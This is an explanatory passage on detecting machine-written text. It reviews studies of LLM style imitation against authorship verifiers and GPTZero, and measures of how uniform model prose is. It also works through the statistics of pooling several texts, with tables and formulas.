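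A few-shot style detector may behave differently, because it measures similarity to a sample of machine text and doesn't need to assume that people write more varied prose. It could still fail if the sample came from a chatbot's default prose and the query from a model trained on Austen. LUSR's one-class version may be more likely to fail, because it labels anything far from a fixed centre as human. The closest evidence is Sawant's experiment with LUAR, in which Qwen 3's imitations of different bloggers stayed much closer to one another than to the real bloggers. But Qwen 3 was given only instructions and examples, and further training on one author probably changes a model's style more than prompting does.

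### How close the imitations come

Machine text can fool a detector without imitating a person's style well. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, asked six models from 2024 and early 2025 to imitate the writing of 400 ordinary people. For each person, a model received five of their texts and a summary of a sixth, which it had to write in their style. Verification models, which were 88 to 91 per cent accurate on pairs of human texts, then judged whether the imitation and the real text had the same author.

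The table gives the share of imitations that the verification models accepted. The ranges cover six models with examples and four without.

| Kind of writing | Authors | Summary only | Summary and five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 50 | 93–94% | 95–97% |
| E-mails | 150 | 85–86% | 96–97% |
| Reddit posts | 100 | 49–57% | 50–66% |
| Blogs | 100 | 8–10% | 17–21% |

The news result is weak evidence of successful imitation because the models did almost as well without seeing any of the journalist's work. Each journalist in this collection covers a fixed beat, so an article's summary already points to its author. Blogs are a better test of style because the summary alone achieves little there. Five examples doubled the acceptance rate, but the verification models still rejected about four out of five imitations. Varying the number of examples from two to ten made little difference,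 so a shortage of samples does not seem to be the main obstacle.

The commercial detector GPTZero gave similar results. It classified at least 99 per cent of the human texts as human. It misclassified at most 21 per cent of the imitations as human in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and kind of writing, and at most 55 per cent in the other three.

These figures probably understate what current models can do, and Wang and colleagues did not train any model on a person's writing. Even so, the commercial detectors in Epoch AI's July 2026 test caught 87 per cent of imitations by much newer models.

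The findings are compatible with StyloBench. A model only has to write less predictably to mislead a detector that looks for predictable prose, but it has to reproduce many small habits together to pass as a particular blogger. An authorship encoder should therefore be harder to mislead than a single measure of predictability, if it captures enough of those habits. Someone who has genuine earlier writing by the supposed author can also compare the disputed text with that writing instead of with samples of machine text. The blog results suggest that this comparison would expose most prompted imitations, but the news results show how a shared topic can hide them.

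### Whether newer models write more alike

Few-shot detection works best when a model's texts vary little. Evidence on whether newer models' texts vary less than people's is mixed and depends on what researchers measure.

Zanotto and Aroyehun compared the variability of texts by people and 11 models, measuring it for each source as the standard deviation of the texts' distances from that source's average text. On ten linguistic features, such as sentence length and the depth of grammatical structure, newer models varied less than people, and their levels of variability were increasingly similar to one another. On StyleDistance vectors, however, chat models varied about as much as people, and models without chat training varied less. The evidence for growing uniformity therefore comes from the ten features, not from the style representation that a detector would use.

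Two models with a similar amount of variation can still differ in style, since their texts can scatter equally widely around different centres. The measure can also miss variety altogether. If every text lay at a distance of exactly 1 from the average, but in a different direction, the standard deviation of the distances would be 0. The "newer" models are GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now three years old.

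Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, used a measure that avoids the problem with distances. They counted 67 grammatical and lexical features in texts of about 400 tokens and compared whole collections with the squared maximum mean discrepancy,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\overline{k(x,x')}+\overline{k(y,y')}-2\,\overline{k(x,y)}.$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are texts from one collection, $y$ and $y'$ are texts from the other, and $k$ is a similarity that decreases as their feature counts differ more. The bars denote averages over all pairs. The result is near 0 when texts are as similar to texts in the other collection as to texts in their own.

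Seven open models wrote conversations, academic introductions, instructions, stories and news. In every case the model's 600 texts differed more from human texts than two human collections of the same size differed from each other. Showing the models up to three human examples narrowed this difference only a little. The models' texts also varied less than the human texts in every kind of writing except conversation. Models from one family tended to resemble each other, which fits the earlier evidence that it is better to treat a family as one author than to treat each version as a separate author.

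Chat training may be part of the cause. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) reports that base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, generally match the styles of human genres better than instruction-tuned models do. It also reports that models depart from human writing in different ways, so there is no single "AI language". *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) reports that seven models' answers to creativity tests differed from one another far less than people's answers did. But that study measured meaning, so it is evidence of similar ideas, not of similar styles.

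### Judging several texts together

*Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (2026) reports that machine text adapted to specific human styles evaded style-based detectors too, but became distinguishable again as researchers pooled more documents.

Statistics explains why. Suppose a detector gives each text a score, and machine texts score higher than human texts by one standard deviation on average. The two groups overlap heavily, so a threshold that flags 1 per cent of human texts catches only 9 per cent of machine texts. Averaging the scores of $k$ texts by one source leaves the gap between the groups unchanged but shrinks the random variation. If $\delta$ is the gap and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of a single score, the separation becomes

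$$d_k=\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores of texts by the same source. With independent texts, $\rho$ is 0 and the separation grows with the square root of $k$. The table assumes scores that follow a bell curve and gives the share of machine groups caught at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

| Texts in the group | Independent texts | Correlation of 0.2 |
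|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 5 | 46% | 25% |
| 10 | 80% | 33% |
| 20 | 98% | 39% |

Correlation matters because pooling averages out only the differences between one text and the next. Some people's writing consistently resembles machine text, so all their texts score too high. Pooling more of their texts does not correct this error and can make a false accusation look better supported. With a correlation of 0.2, no number of texts would raise the detection rate above 46 per cent. The gains observed from pooling, such as LUAR's rise from 74 to 92 per cent when groups grew from five texts to ten, therefore depend on how varied each source's texts are.

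The same reasoning applies to imitations. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probability distributions of the style vectors of a person's texts and of a model's imitations, and define their overlap as

$$B=\int\sqrt{p(x)\,q(x)}\,dx.$$

$B$ measures the overlap between the two distributions and is 1 if they are identical and smaller otherwise. For $k$ independent texts, the false-alarm rate and miss rate of the best possible test add up to at most $B^k$. If $B$ is 0.9, this limit is 0.9 for one text, which guarantees little improvement over guessing, but it falls to 0.35 for ten texts, 0.12 for twenty and 0.005 for fifty. A perfect imitation has a $B$ of 1 and can't be detected from any number of texts. Any other imitation can in principle be detected with enough texts, but the best test requires knowing both distributions, and an investigator has only samples.

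Nieth and colleagues compared two collections of human news articles, between which the measured difference should be close to zero. The difference fell sharply as the collections grew from 50 to 400 texts. With only 50 texts, sampling noise could hide a small but real difference between human and machine writing.

Several texts from one source are often available. A social media account has a history of posts, a reviewer may have rated dozens of products, and a school has a pupil's essays from the whole year. Publishers can divide a novel into chapters, though these add less evidence than separate works because they are more alike. Sometimes there is only one text, such as a job application or an anonymous letter.

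Pooling also requires the texts to share a source. If an account holder wrote seven of ten posts and a model wrote three, the average moves only 30 per cent as far towards the machine scores as it would if the model had written all ten. In the independent case above, the detection rate then drops from 80 to 8 per cent, slightly below the rate for a single machine text. A pupil who uses a chatbot for one essay in ten would be even harder to detect by pooling. The method works best on accounts that publish machine text all the time, such as those of spammers and fake reviewers.
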